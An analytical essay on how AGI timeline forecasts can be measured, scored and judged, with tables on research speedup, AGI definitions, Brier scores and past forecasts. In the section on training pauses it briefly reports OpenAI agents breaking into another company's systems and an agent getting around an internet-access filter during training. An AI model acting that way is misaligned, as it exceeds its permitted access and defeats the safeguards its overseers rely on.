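If more cautious researchers are right about how much work remains, doubling the pace of research would not be enough for most short forecasts to come true. Ten years of work at the old pace, the amount Karpathy's date suggests, would still take five years at twice that pace. For most short forecasts to hold, the pace would have to keep rising. The last column assumes that research now moves at twice the old pace and that the pace doubles smoothly every year.

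| Work remaining at the old pace | Time needed if the pace stays at twice the old one | Time needed if the pace also doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 years 6 months | About 1 year 5 months |
| 10 years | 5 years | About 2 years 2 months |
| 20 years | 10 years | About 3 years |

If the doubling continues, even a sceptic who thinks 20 years of work remain should expect AGI around the end of 2029. That date is extrapolated from only one year of acceleration at one company, and it treats all kinds of progress as interchangeable. Faster gains on coding benchmarks may do little for continual learning, and cheaper experiments may not bring a missing breakthrough any sooner. Karpathy and Hassabis may also have allowed for help from AI when they gave their dates, in which case the table counts that help twice.

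### The measurement that would decide

Sarma and colleagues call AI's speedup of AI research the most relevant warning sign of rapid gains, and want companies to measure it in a standard way. Epoch AI has proposed a common list of research tasks for this purpose, and OpenAI used the list to sort its agents' work. But a better count of tasks would still not show whether *s* is larger than *d*.

An experiment could measure *s*, how many times faster research goes with a year's improvement in models, and *d*, how many times harder the research problems become in that year. A company would randomly assign its research teams to two groups with the same computing power, one using its newest model and the other a model from a year ago. Both groups would look for ways to reach a fixed level of ability with less computation, and independent judges would check the improvements. If the teams with the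 newest model found an improvement of a given size in half the time, *s* would be 2. If the teams with the older model took 1.4 times as long as similar teams had taken with the same model a year earlier, *d* would be 1.4. A loop with those values would sustain itself, because each cycle would take 70% as long as the last.

Companies have little incentive to run this experiment, since they would have to leave some of their researchers with an outdated model while competing with other companies. It would be easier for METR to repeat its assessment in October 2027, less than three months before Musk's deadline for "anything digital", with allowance for any pauses in training. If Anthropic's models were then improving about four times as fast as before October 2025, without faster growth in staff or computing power, the case for a self-sustaining loop would be much stronger. If they were still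 improving about twice as fast, AI had probably given research a large one-time boost.

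## How a forecast of AGI can be judged right or wrong

Judging a forecast of AGI requires a rule for deciding whether AGI has arrived and a method for scoring the forecast against the outcome. The scoring is simple arithmetic, but people have disputed the rule all year.

### Fixed tests

One option is to write the tests down in advance. The easier of the two Metaculus questions on AGI requires a single system that can:

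- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that no longer runs
- score at least 90% on a test of common sense, such as working out what a pronoun in a sentence refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play

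The system also has to be "unified", which rules out four separate programs joined together. For example, it should be able to explain its answer to an exam problem or name the objects in the game while it plays.

Metaculus says a typical college-educated person could easily do all the tasks in its easier question. The harder question requires only that "at least some humans" can do each task, according to the copy on Manifold. According to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, the harder question includes a two-hour Turing test in which judges can exchange images and audio with the system, and it requires a robot under the system's control to assemble a one-eighth-scale model car.

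Fixed tests become harder to apply as AI training changes. The easier question requires that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, but companies now train on a large part of the web and rarely publish what they used. Most leading models may therefore break this rule, and outsiders can't check.

A system could also pass every test without being general. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that its creator would judge this to have happened with Metaculus's harder question. The market was tiny and used play money, so the figure is weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable.

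### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its tests, which cover ten domains, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which mental abilities tend to go together in people. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI.

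| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A straight line through the two models' totals, which are 30 points and about 29 months apart, would reach 100 in early 2029. This assumes that later models will be able to store long-term memories. Both models scored zero for that ability, and a system that stays at zero there can't score above 90.

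Several researchers also object to the total score because of that zero. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions should be called generally intelligent, however high its other scores are. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the ordinary average, which lets strong domains make up for weak ones. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They say that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

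They say that 100 points describes a highly proficient person who has mastered every domain, and that many college graduates would fall short. Their standard is therefore stricter than Legg's minimal AGI.

The measure's main problem in 2026 is that hardly anyone applies it to new models. In August, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed GPT-5's 57 as the latest score on their website. A November paper, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), also took its scores for a frontier model from the original tables. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues called 100 points "unlikely in the next year". They were almost certainly right, since the memory problem is still unsolved, but no one has published a score that would confirm it.

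### A vote

A panel can notice things that a list of tests leaves out. Metaculus uses a vote only if people dispute whether a system qualifies, in which case the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority. The Forecasting Research Institute instead made the panel's agreement the event to be forecast, asking its experts when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists.

A delay in recognising an AGI can affect its recorded date as well as the verdict on a forecast. If experts take three years to accept that a system is an AGI, the institute's date will be three years late. Metaculus would instead backdate its arrival to the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities. A forecast of AGI by the end of 2026 could therefore look wrong in January 2027 but turn out in 2029 to have been right, and a sceptic's score would then fall from excellent to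 terrible.

A panel's judgment is also only as reliable as its members, and three experts who share an employer or favour the same theory are not much more reliable than one.

### The claims that AGI is already here

In March 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said "We've achieved AGI" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). He was using a modest definition. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports that he had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero.

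The bigger argument began on 3 September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that Brockman believed AGI had arrived but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived". Brockman shared the post and added that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

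Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's launch speech as a historical claim, like saying that the first smartphone began the smartphone era, and points out that OpenAI had no measurement showing that Astra was AGI. This is a fair reading, and it means that Brockman's statement can't be scored as right or wrong, or used to settle anyone's forecast.

Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and called the announcement an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". According to Fortune (2026), he also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Huang could be right even if he had one, but other people would need his definition of AGI to check his claim.

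At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was optimistic about AI progress, bet at odds of 10 to 1 on whether AI could do ten difficult tasks they had chosen. At those odds, the person who stakes ten times as much expects to gain only if their chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of the ten. By 6 September he thought Astra might manage one or two.

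According to The Decoder, LeCun used a different standard in May, before Astra came out. He said that someone shows intelligence by solving new problems without prior training. No person could meet that standard literally, because adults bring decades of experience to every problem. In a looser sense, Astra did something like it when it mastered games that were new to it, unless its developers had trained it on close imitations.

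ARC Prize, which made those games, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". In its best setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The foundation still refused to call Astra AGI. It had said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it hadn't changed its standard in response to the result.

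Forrester, a research and consulting firm, came to the opposite conclusion in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It judged Astra to be just over the threshold on two of its three criteria, and it classes systems at this stage as "competent" AGI.

| Standard | Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | Unclear | Outsiders can't check how many SAT exams were in its training data |
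| Metaculus, harder question | Almost certainly not | It is poor at controlling even simulated robots |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Almost certainly not | It doesn't keep learning between tasks |
| Marcus and Brundage | No | One or two tasks out of ten, by Marcus's estimate |
| ARC Prize | Not claimed | The games are simpler and more predictable than the real world |
| Forrester | Yes, barely | Just over the threshold on two criteria out of three |
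| Huang | Yes | No definition given |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) found the same pattern before Astra existed. It tested, against five families of definition, the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on psychological testing, learning efficiency, or ranked capability levels did not, and the economic ones required evidence about jobs that wasn't available. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so his verdicts need an independent check. But even perfect information about Astra wouldn't resolve the disagreement he describes.

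### What one miss is worth

Suppose three people gave probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% for AGI by the end of 2026, and they agreed in advance on one of these standards. The usual way to mark them is the Brier score. If *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Forecast | Score if AGI doesn't arrive | Score if it does |
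|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The person at 50% gets 0.25 either way, so a single result can't show whether even odds were wise.

Forecasters can't expect to improve their score by exaggerating. If someone believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*, their expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 10% and says so has an expected score of 0.09. Announcing 90% to get into the news would raise it to 0.73.

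A good score on one question is weak evidence of good judgment, though. Suppose we're sure that one of two forecasters has the right probability but have no idea which, so we give each 50% of our trust. One said 10% and the other 50%. If AGI doesn't arrive, the first had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second a 50% chance. By Bayes' rule, we should then give the first forecaster

0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64%

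of our trust. This is only a small move from 50%, and a reader who started out with 80% trust in the more optimistic forecaster should still prefer that person, at 69%. The miss does much more damage to someone who said 90%, because that person had given the actual outcome only a 10% chance. Against that forecaster, trust in the one who said 10% goes up to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%.

AGI's arrival would be more informative than its absence. If AGI came, trust in the person who said 50% would rise from 50% to 83%, and trust in the person who said 10% would fall to 17%. Sceptics of short timelines therefore tend to gain a little credibility each year that AGI doesn't arrive, and would lose a lot in the year it did.

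### Why repeated misses are worse

A forecaster who gives even odds of AGI within two years, and repeats the forecast after each miss, builds a record that can be checked. If those odds were right each time, the chance of three misses in a row would be one in eight, which is unlucky but not extraordinary. If a second forecaster's odds of 10% were right each time, the chance would be 73%. Someone who initially trusted both forecasters equally would now think it 85% likely that the more cautious one was right. Reaching 95% would take five misses, or ten years. A forecaster who gave 90% each time could be discredited much sooner, because the chance of three misses in a row would be one in a thousand if those odds were right.

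Three forecasts count as separate tests only if they cover separate periods. In 2026, Musk made several forecasts that all expire around the end of 2027. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, that is closer to one miss than to several. The same applies when three executives make the same prediction for the same reasons.

Critics who single out the forecaster with the worst record after the results are in may mistake bad luck for bad judgment. If eight well-calibrated forecasters each give three independent events a 50 percent chance, on average one of them will miss all three.

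Judging AGI forecasts is still mostly theoretical. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because researchers can't measure calibration until many forecasts have resolved.

### Forecasts that escape a score

A forecast that AGI "could" arrive by a certain date can't be given a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if AGI arrives, 0 if it doesn't), because "could" doesn't specify a probability. If the date passes without AGI, a forecaster who meant 3% would score 0.0009 and one who meant 90% would score 0.81, with lower scores being better. But since neither gave a number, both could later claim to have meant something close to 3%.

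A forecaster can also change what counts as AGI. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to an essay in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) accuse people who say AGI has arrived of doing this. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, but that some writers now use it to mean high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work.

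They have a point about benchmarks, but the original standard was less clear than they suggest. The formal definition they cite, from Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007, is of intelligence rather than AGI, and Legg regrets that no one defined AGI at the start. People also raise their standards, as Oriol Vinyals has since 2019, and a forecast can then look wrong even though it came true by its original standard.

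Brockman's forecast shows how hard it is to judge a prediction when its target is loosely defined. Earlier in 2026 he said that he was "70 to 80% there" and that AGI would come within a couple of years. He expected its abilities to be uneven, but he expected it to be able to do at least almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. That minimum is nearly testable, and Astra seems to fall short of it, since it scores under 9% on a benchmark of legal work. But in September Brockman didn't say whether the minimum still applied.

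People can check a forecast of AGI if the forecaster names the standard and the judge along with the date. For example, a forecaster could predict that the Metaculus author and two experts will agree by a given date that the standard has been met.

### If nobody stops the training

Amodei's forecast of June 2026 depends on the scaling laws continuing to hold. Conditional forecasts like this are legitimate, but they should be scored only if the condition comes true. There must also be a way to test the condition, because otherwise a forecaster who turns out wrong can decide afterwards that the condition failed.

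Many forecasters leave out a more basic condition: that companies keep training new models. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into another AI company's systems, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an agent at OpenAI got around a filter on its internet access during training, and the company said it would pause other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also dropped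 the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Further pauses are quite possible. On the day Huang declared that AGI had arrived, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

How much this matters depends on the length of the pause. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI in two years of uninterrupted work, with the same chance of success in each month that remains. If every company stopped completely for part of that time, the chance would become:

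| Length of the pause | Chance of AGI within the two years |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Two weeks | 49% |
| Six months | 41% |
| One year | 29% |

The August pauses were far too short, and covered too little of the industry, to excuse a wrong forecast. A year-long pause would change the forecast completely. A careful forecaster would give one probability that assumes uninterrupted progress and another that allows for pauses, and would say in advance how many months of lost training would void the first.

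Throwing out the forecasts that a pause interrupts can also bias a forecaster's record. Companies mostly pause when a model alarms them, which is more likely if the model is very capable. The periods without a pause will therefore include a disproportionate share of those with slow progress. Someone who gives good odds of AGI "if nobody pauses" could have a poor record mainly because the periods of fast progress, when AGI was most likely, were never counted. A forecast that includes the risk of a pause avoids this problem because it is scored whether or not a pause happens.

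### Scoring nearer questions

Sarma and colleagues suggest holding forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, which would produce results within months, so people would not have to wait ten years to learn whom to believe. The best milestones are those on which the two sides disagree. If a reader trusts both sides equally, and one side gives an event an 80% chance while the other gives it 20%, a single result would raise trust in whichever side was closer from 50% to 80%. Three separate results favoring the same side would raise it to 98%. Three failed AGI forecasts at 50% would take six years and raise trust in the other side only to 85%.

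Such questions are hard to find. Neither side has given probabilities for the events below, so the middle columns are guesses based on each side's arguments.

| Event by the end of 2027 | People who expect AGI by then | LeCun | Would the result help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves another famous mathematical conjecture | Likely | Possible, since he accepts that AI is good at mathematics | Not much |
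| A robot clears tables in homes it has never seen | Divided, since many define AGI without a body | Unlikely | Somewhat |
| An AI gets steadily better at one office job for six months without retraining | Likely | Unlikely | Yes |

ARC-AGI-3 shows that even well-chosen questions have a weakness. Before the test's launch, ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people to learn a new game. This prediction was clear and concerned an ability that seemed central to general intelligence. It failed within about six months, so anyone who had bet on fast progress on that test was right.

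But it didn't settle whether AGI was near. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize had written that its games require the same abilities as real-world tasks, such as planning and adapting to something new. In September it stressed how limited the games are. Both statements can be true, because real work may require all of those abilities and many others. But a reader who took the first statement to mean that success in the games would carry over to jobs would have been misled.

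Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years, partly because developers train for them and partly because the questions leak into training data. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to rephrase the questions or write similar new ones. This reduces the effect of leaks, but a model that does well on tests in general can still do poorly at work that no one has turned into a test.

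Marcus suspects that Astra is best at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and that it will have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. A forecaster with this view could predict every benchmark result correctly, tie for first place in a forecasting tournament with people who expect AGI next year, and still think AGI is a long way off. To separate them, the tournament would have to include messy work, such as running a small office for six months, with human judges and tasks not announced in advance.

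Forecasters could also say beforehand how much each result would change their minds. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 60% if an AI passes the office test and 20% if it fails, and thinks the two results are equally likely. Their overall forecast must then be 40%, and the result would move it by 20 percentage points either way. If their two numbers were 42% and 38%, the result would barely change their forecast, and a sceptic could reasonably ask what evidence would change it more.

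## How earlier forecasts turned out, and whether interests explain the errors

Some forecasts in this dispute have already reached their deadlines, and several more will this winter. Both sides have made claims specific enough to judge in the same way, by comparing their wording and deadlines with what happened. Most of the industry forecasts below come from *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly round-up on the forum LessWrong.

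| Forecaster | Words | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human", "probably" | About the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes "90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Marcus, 2025 | No system solves more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage | End of 2025 | Right |
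| Julian Schrittwieser, AI researcher, 2025 | Models work alone for "full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | Right on METR's tasks, at 50% success |
| Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence "next year for sure", if not in 2025 | End of 2026 | Open, almost certainly wrong |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge" | Early 2027 | Open |
| LeCun, 2023 | AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years" | 2028 | Open |
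| LeCun, 2024 | Language models "can't really reason" | None | Wrong for maths and code |

### The forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2025, AI was better than any person at some things and much worse at others, so the round-up marks Musk's forecast "mostly false". Musk had called the forecast a guess.

Amodei's miss is harder to excuse, because his own company could measure what he was forecasting. Claude still wrote only about 80% of new code at Anthropic in mid-2026, well after the deadline, and Anthropic uses AI far more heavily than most employers. According to the round-up, counting lines of code is the wrong test anyway.

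Of the twelve forecasts about 2025 that the author grades, nine overestimated AI progress. Marcus's was right, another was partly right, and one underestimated progress by predicting that language models would keep failing a certain kind of word puzzle. The author points out that this isn't a fair sample, since people who make bold forecasts about the next year mostly expect a lot from AI.

One of the nine gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, but Levent Alpöge produced a proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude less than eleven months after the deadline. The forecaster was wrong about the year and the company, but was closer than someone who expected such a proof to take decades.

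### The forecasts that expire this winter

Musk's forecast of digital superintelligence for 2026 has a few weeks left. He defined it as "smarter than any human at anything", and the best models still fail more than nine in ten tasks on a benchmark of legal work. He may count the forecast as a success, since he declared in November that superintelligence had arrived. In August, however, he had forecast superhuman ability at everything digital for the end of 2027. About a week after his November declaration, he again wrote that superintelligence and robots "will vastly outperform humans", in a post quoted in AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities*.

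AzerNEWS reports that Musk once forecast AGI for 2029. He later changed the date to the end of 2025, then to 2026 and then to 2027. The 2029 forecast, the oldest of these, may still prove the most accurate. Between April 2024 and August 2026, a span of about 28 months, his predicted date moved two years later. If it kept moving at that rate, the predicted date would arrive around 2035, but this extrapolation is weak because it rests on two forecasts of slightly different things.

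Anthropic forecasts powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and defines it much as Amodei does, including Nobel-level ability in most disciplines. Today's models come closest to meeting another part of the definition, working alone on long tasks. Their one spectacular result in mathematics falls far short of Nobel-level ability in most disciplines, and on OSWorld the best model still makes a mistake in 45 out of 100 desktop tasks. Models would have to improve very greatly by about March for Anthropic's forecast to come true.

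In June 2026, Amodei forecast that powerful AI would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028, later than the date his company had given the White House. His own forecast has hardly changed since 2025, when he said that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" was "quite likely" within two to three years, meaning 2027 or 2028. He also forecast that AI would do the work of all software developers by January. That forecast will almost certainly prove wrong, because people still choose and check nearly all of what Claude does at Anthropic.

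Kevin Roose, a technology journalist, made a safer forecast in 2025 when he said that one or more AI companies would probably *claim* to have created AGI in 2026 or 2027. What Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman said about GPT-6 Astra in September has nearly fulfilled that forecast.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

The most detailed short-timeline forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published in April 2025. The group's rough median for a "superhuman coder" was 2028 by then, though people often treat the title as their prediction. Lifland explained in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

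The AI Futures Project then graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each number in the scenario, it estimated how fast progress had been relative to the forecast, with 1 meaning the same pace. A gain forecast to take six months that took twelve would score 0.5.

| Measure | What the authors expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
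| Leading company's annual revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, progress ran at roughly 65% of the forecast pace. The authors calculated that figure by averaging within each category and then across categories. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the fifteen concern computing power, which grew about as expected, and the authors didn't want those seven to outweigh the rest. They later said the true figure was "more like 75%".

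The projected date depends on which average is used. In the scenario, AI goes from doing all the coding to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after publication, during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between 28 and 44 months after publication, or from August 2027 to the end of 2028. The group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so it preferred a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

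Some of the marks are also open to dispute. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error. The worst mark was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the group explained that the mark was low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025, and that the speedup itself hadn't grown nearly as slowly as the mark implies.

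That last item matters most for the scenario's later chapters, and it has since recovered. The scenario projected that AI research would run 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's autumn estimate for Anthropic is about two times, although METR measured overall progress and attributed some of the gain to other causes. The group pushed its dates back after a slow 2025, then pulled them forward to 2027 on the evidence of 2026. It deserves credit for publishing its errors, which hardly anyone else in this dispute has done. But its forecast moved by three years and back within about eighteen months, so it is too unstable to plan around.

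In 2021 Kokotajlo also wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right, apart from some misses. He expected America to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI-written propaganda that didn't arrive. The post's writer co-wrote *AI 2027* and is hardly a neutral judge, but the two predicted dates are easy to check, and both were too late.

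### What the sceptics got wrong

LeCun's forecast of "clearly not in the next 5 years" runs until 2028, the same year as Legg's even-odds forecast, and has held for three years so far. "Clearly" suggests near certainty, so his credibility would suffer greatly if the forecast failed but gain only a little if it held.

LeCun's claims about particular abilities have fared worse. In the same remarks, reported in The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"*, he said that systems trained on 20,000 years' worth of reading may still learn that A equals B without realising that B equals A. He was describing a real failure, since a model of that time could name a celebrity's mother and then fail to name the celebrity when given the mother's name. But the same model could usually reverse the fact if it was in the prompt. LeCun presented this as a failure to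 grasp elementary logic, when it was a problem of recall, because the model had stored the fact in only one direction.

In 2024 he named reasoning, planning, persistent memory and understanding of the physical world as four things that "current AI systems can't do", according to OODA Loop. The complaint about memory still stands and robots remain clumsy, but the complaint about reasoning doesn't hold now that Claude has proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the November proof. Dozens of people compiled it, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted every step.

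According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. By February 2026, LeCun had already stopped denying that AI was good at mathematics. He had changed his mind about what language models could do, but not about their long-term prospects.

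People who are not sceptics have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded that its median expert substantially underestimates progress on benchmarks. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the dangers of advanced AI and took the prospect very seriously, made a larger error in her 2020 model of when developers could afford enough computation to match the brain. According to a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the model was about right on AI spending and the price of computation, but it put algorithmic improvement at 30% a year when the true figure was nearer 200%.

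Over five years, improvement of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, while 200% a year multiplies it by 3⁵, or 243. This one parameter therefore made a careful model with many parameters wrong by a factor of about 65. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition at the 2012 level of performance, where researchers had already found the easy improvements.

### Is there a pattern?

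There is some truth in the view that enthusiasts are wrong about when AGI will come and sceptics are wrong about what AI will do next, but the first half is close to a tautology. Until AGI arrives, every AGI forecast whose deadline has passed was too early, and no forecast can be shown to be too late. A record taken today would therefore show enthusiasts to be wrong about dates even if AGI were coming next spring.

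The second half has too many exceptions. Amodei's near-term forecast about code was too optimistic, and Marcus was right about the ten tasks. Forecasters as a whole also erred in both directions about 2025. In a survey that the AI Futures Project cites, they predicted a year-end score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best model reached 81%. The same forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of AGI companies by about half.

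Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so their errors were larger where the group as a whole overestimated. The analysis doesn't treat the overestimates as a reason for forecasters in general to change their views much. It also notes that forecasters with long timelines may still predict high benchmark scores, since some doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI.

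### Seventy years of predictions

Forecasts that proved too early date back to AI's founders. In 1957 Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, a deadline that passed more than forty years ago. Sceptics of the period were wrong too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even at amateur level, and two years later one beat him. He protested that he had only been describing the programs of the day, a defence LeCun could also make of some of his remarks.

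The usual evidence that experts can't predict AI is a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which first appeared in 2012. They collected 257 statements about the future of AI, reduced the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI to a single year each, and compared them. More than a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made, whatever the decade. They also reported that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like past forecasts that had failed.

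The comparison between experts and non-experts was wrong because of a spreadsheet error, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts found in 2016 and Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless repeated the finding in 2026. The tendency to put AI about twenty years away still holds, and it is a good reason to distrust a round number from someone who doesn't explain how they reached it. It is weak evidence about the forecasts of Musk and Amodei, which give much earlier dates and are backed by a measured trend.

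### Who gains from an early date

Executives who say that AGI is near can attract investors, recruits and the attention of governments. Marcus argues that Musk's forecasting errors are always in the direction that raises his companies' share prices, and that reporters seldom ask about this. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues more broadly that venture capital sustains the promise of AGI, and that the promise lasts because it is about a future too vague for anyone to check.

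That describes forecasts worded with "could" quite well, but it fits the shortest forecasts poorly, because Musk's 2025 date was publicly proved wrong within two years. The paper is also theoretical, drawing on statements by the industry's leaders, and it doesn't test whether people with more to gain give earlier dates.

*‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes LeCun making his own accusation, that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He was talking about effective altruism, so he was accusing them of ideology more than greed. He also called warnings of AI doom bad marketing, and if he's right, they are hard to explain as a sales pitch. Still, Anthropic has recently had a lot to gain from looking like the company that will build AGI, as it floated on the Nasdaq in the same week that Alpöge announced his proof.

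The same question applies to LeCun. In June he told CNBC that AI companies faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, points out that LeCun's startup, AMI Labs, which has about $1 billion in funding, is a bet that the language-model approach is wrong. If investors lose faith in language models, AMI Labs becomes more attractive to them.

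But LeCun held his view before he had a company to promote. In 2024, at an event at Meta's London offices, he called language models "a distraction, a dead end", although Meta employed him and was spending heavily on them. The remark didn't suit his employer, but he did have a stake in the question because his laboratory was working on the alternative.

### Testing the charge

Having a motive to make an argument doesn't make the argument wrong. METR's graph has the same slope whether Amodei or Marcus presents it, and anyone can redo the calculations. Motives matter much more when a forecaster asks people to trust a claim about something outsiders can't see.

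Forecasters' interests do not explain their dates well. People with similar interests can give different dates. Hassabis and Amodei both run leading AI developers, but when they shared a stage in January, their dates were several years apart. Some people without those interests also give early dates. The AI Futures Project sells no AI models and expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Alex Turner, who had already left Google DeepMind, told an NDTV summit in October that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away.

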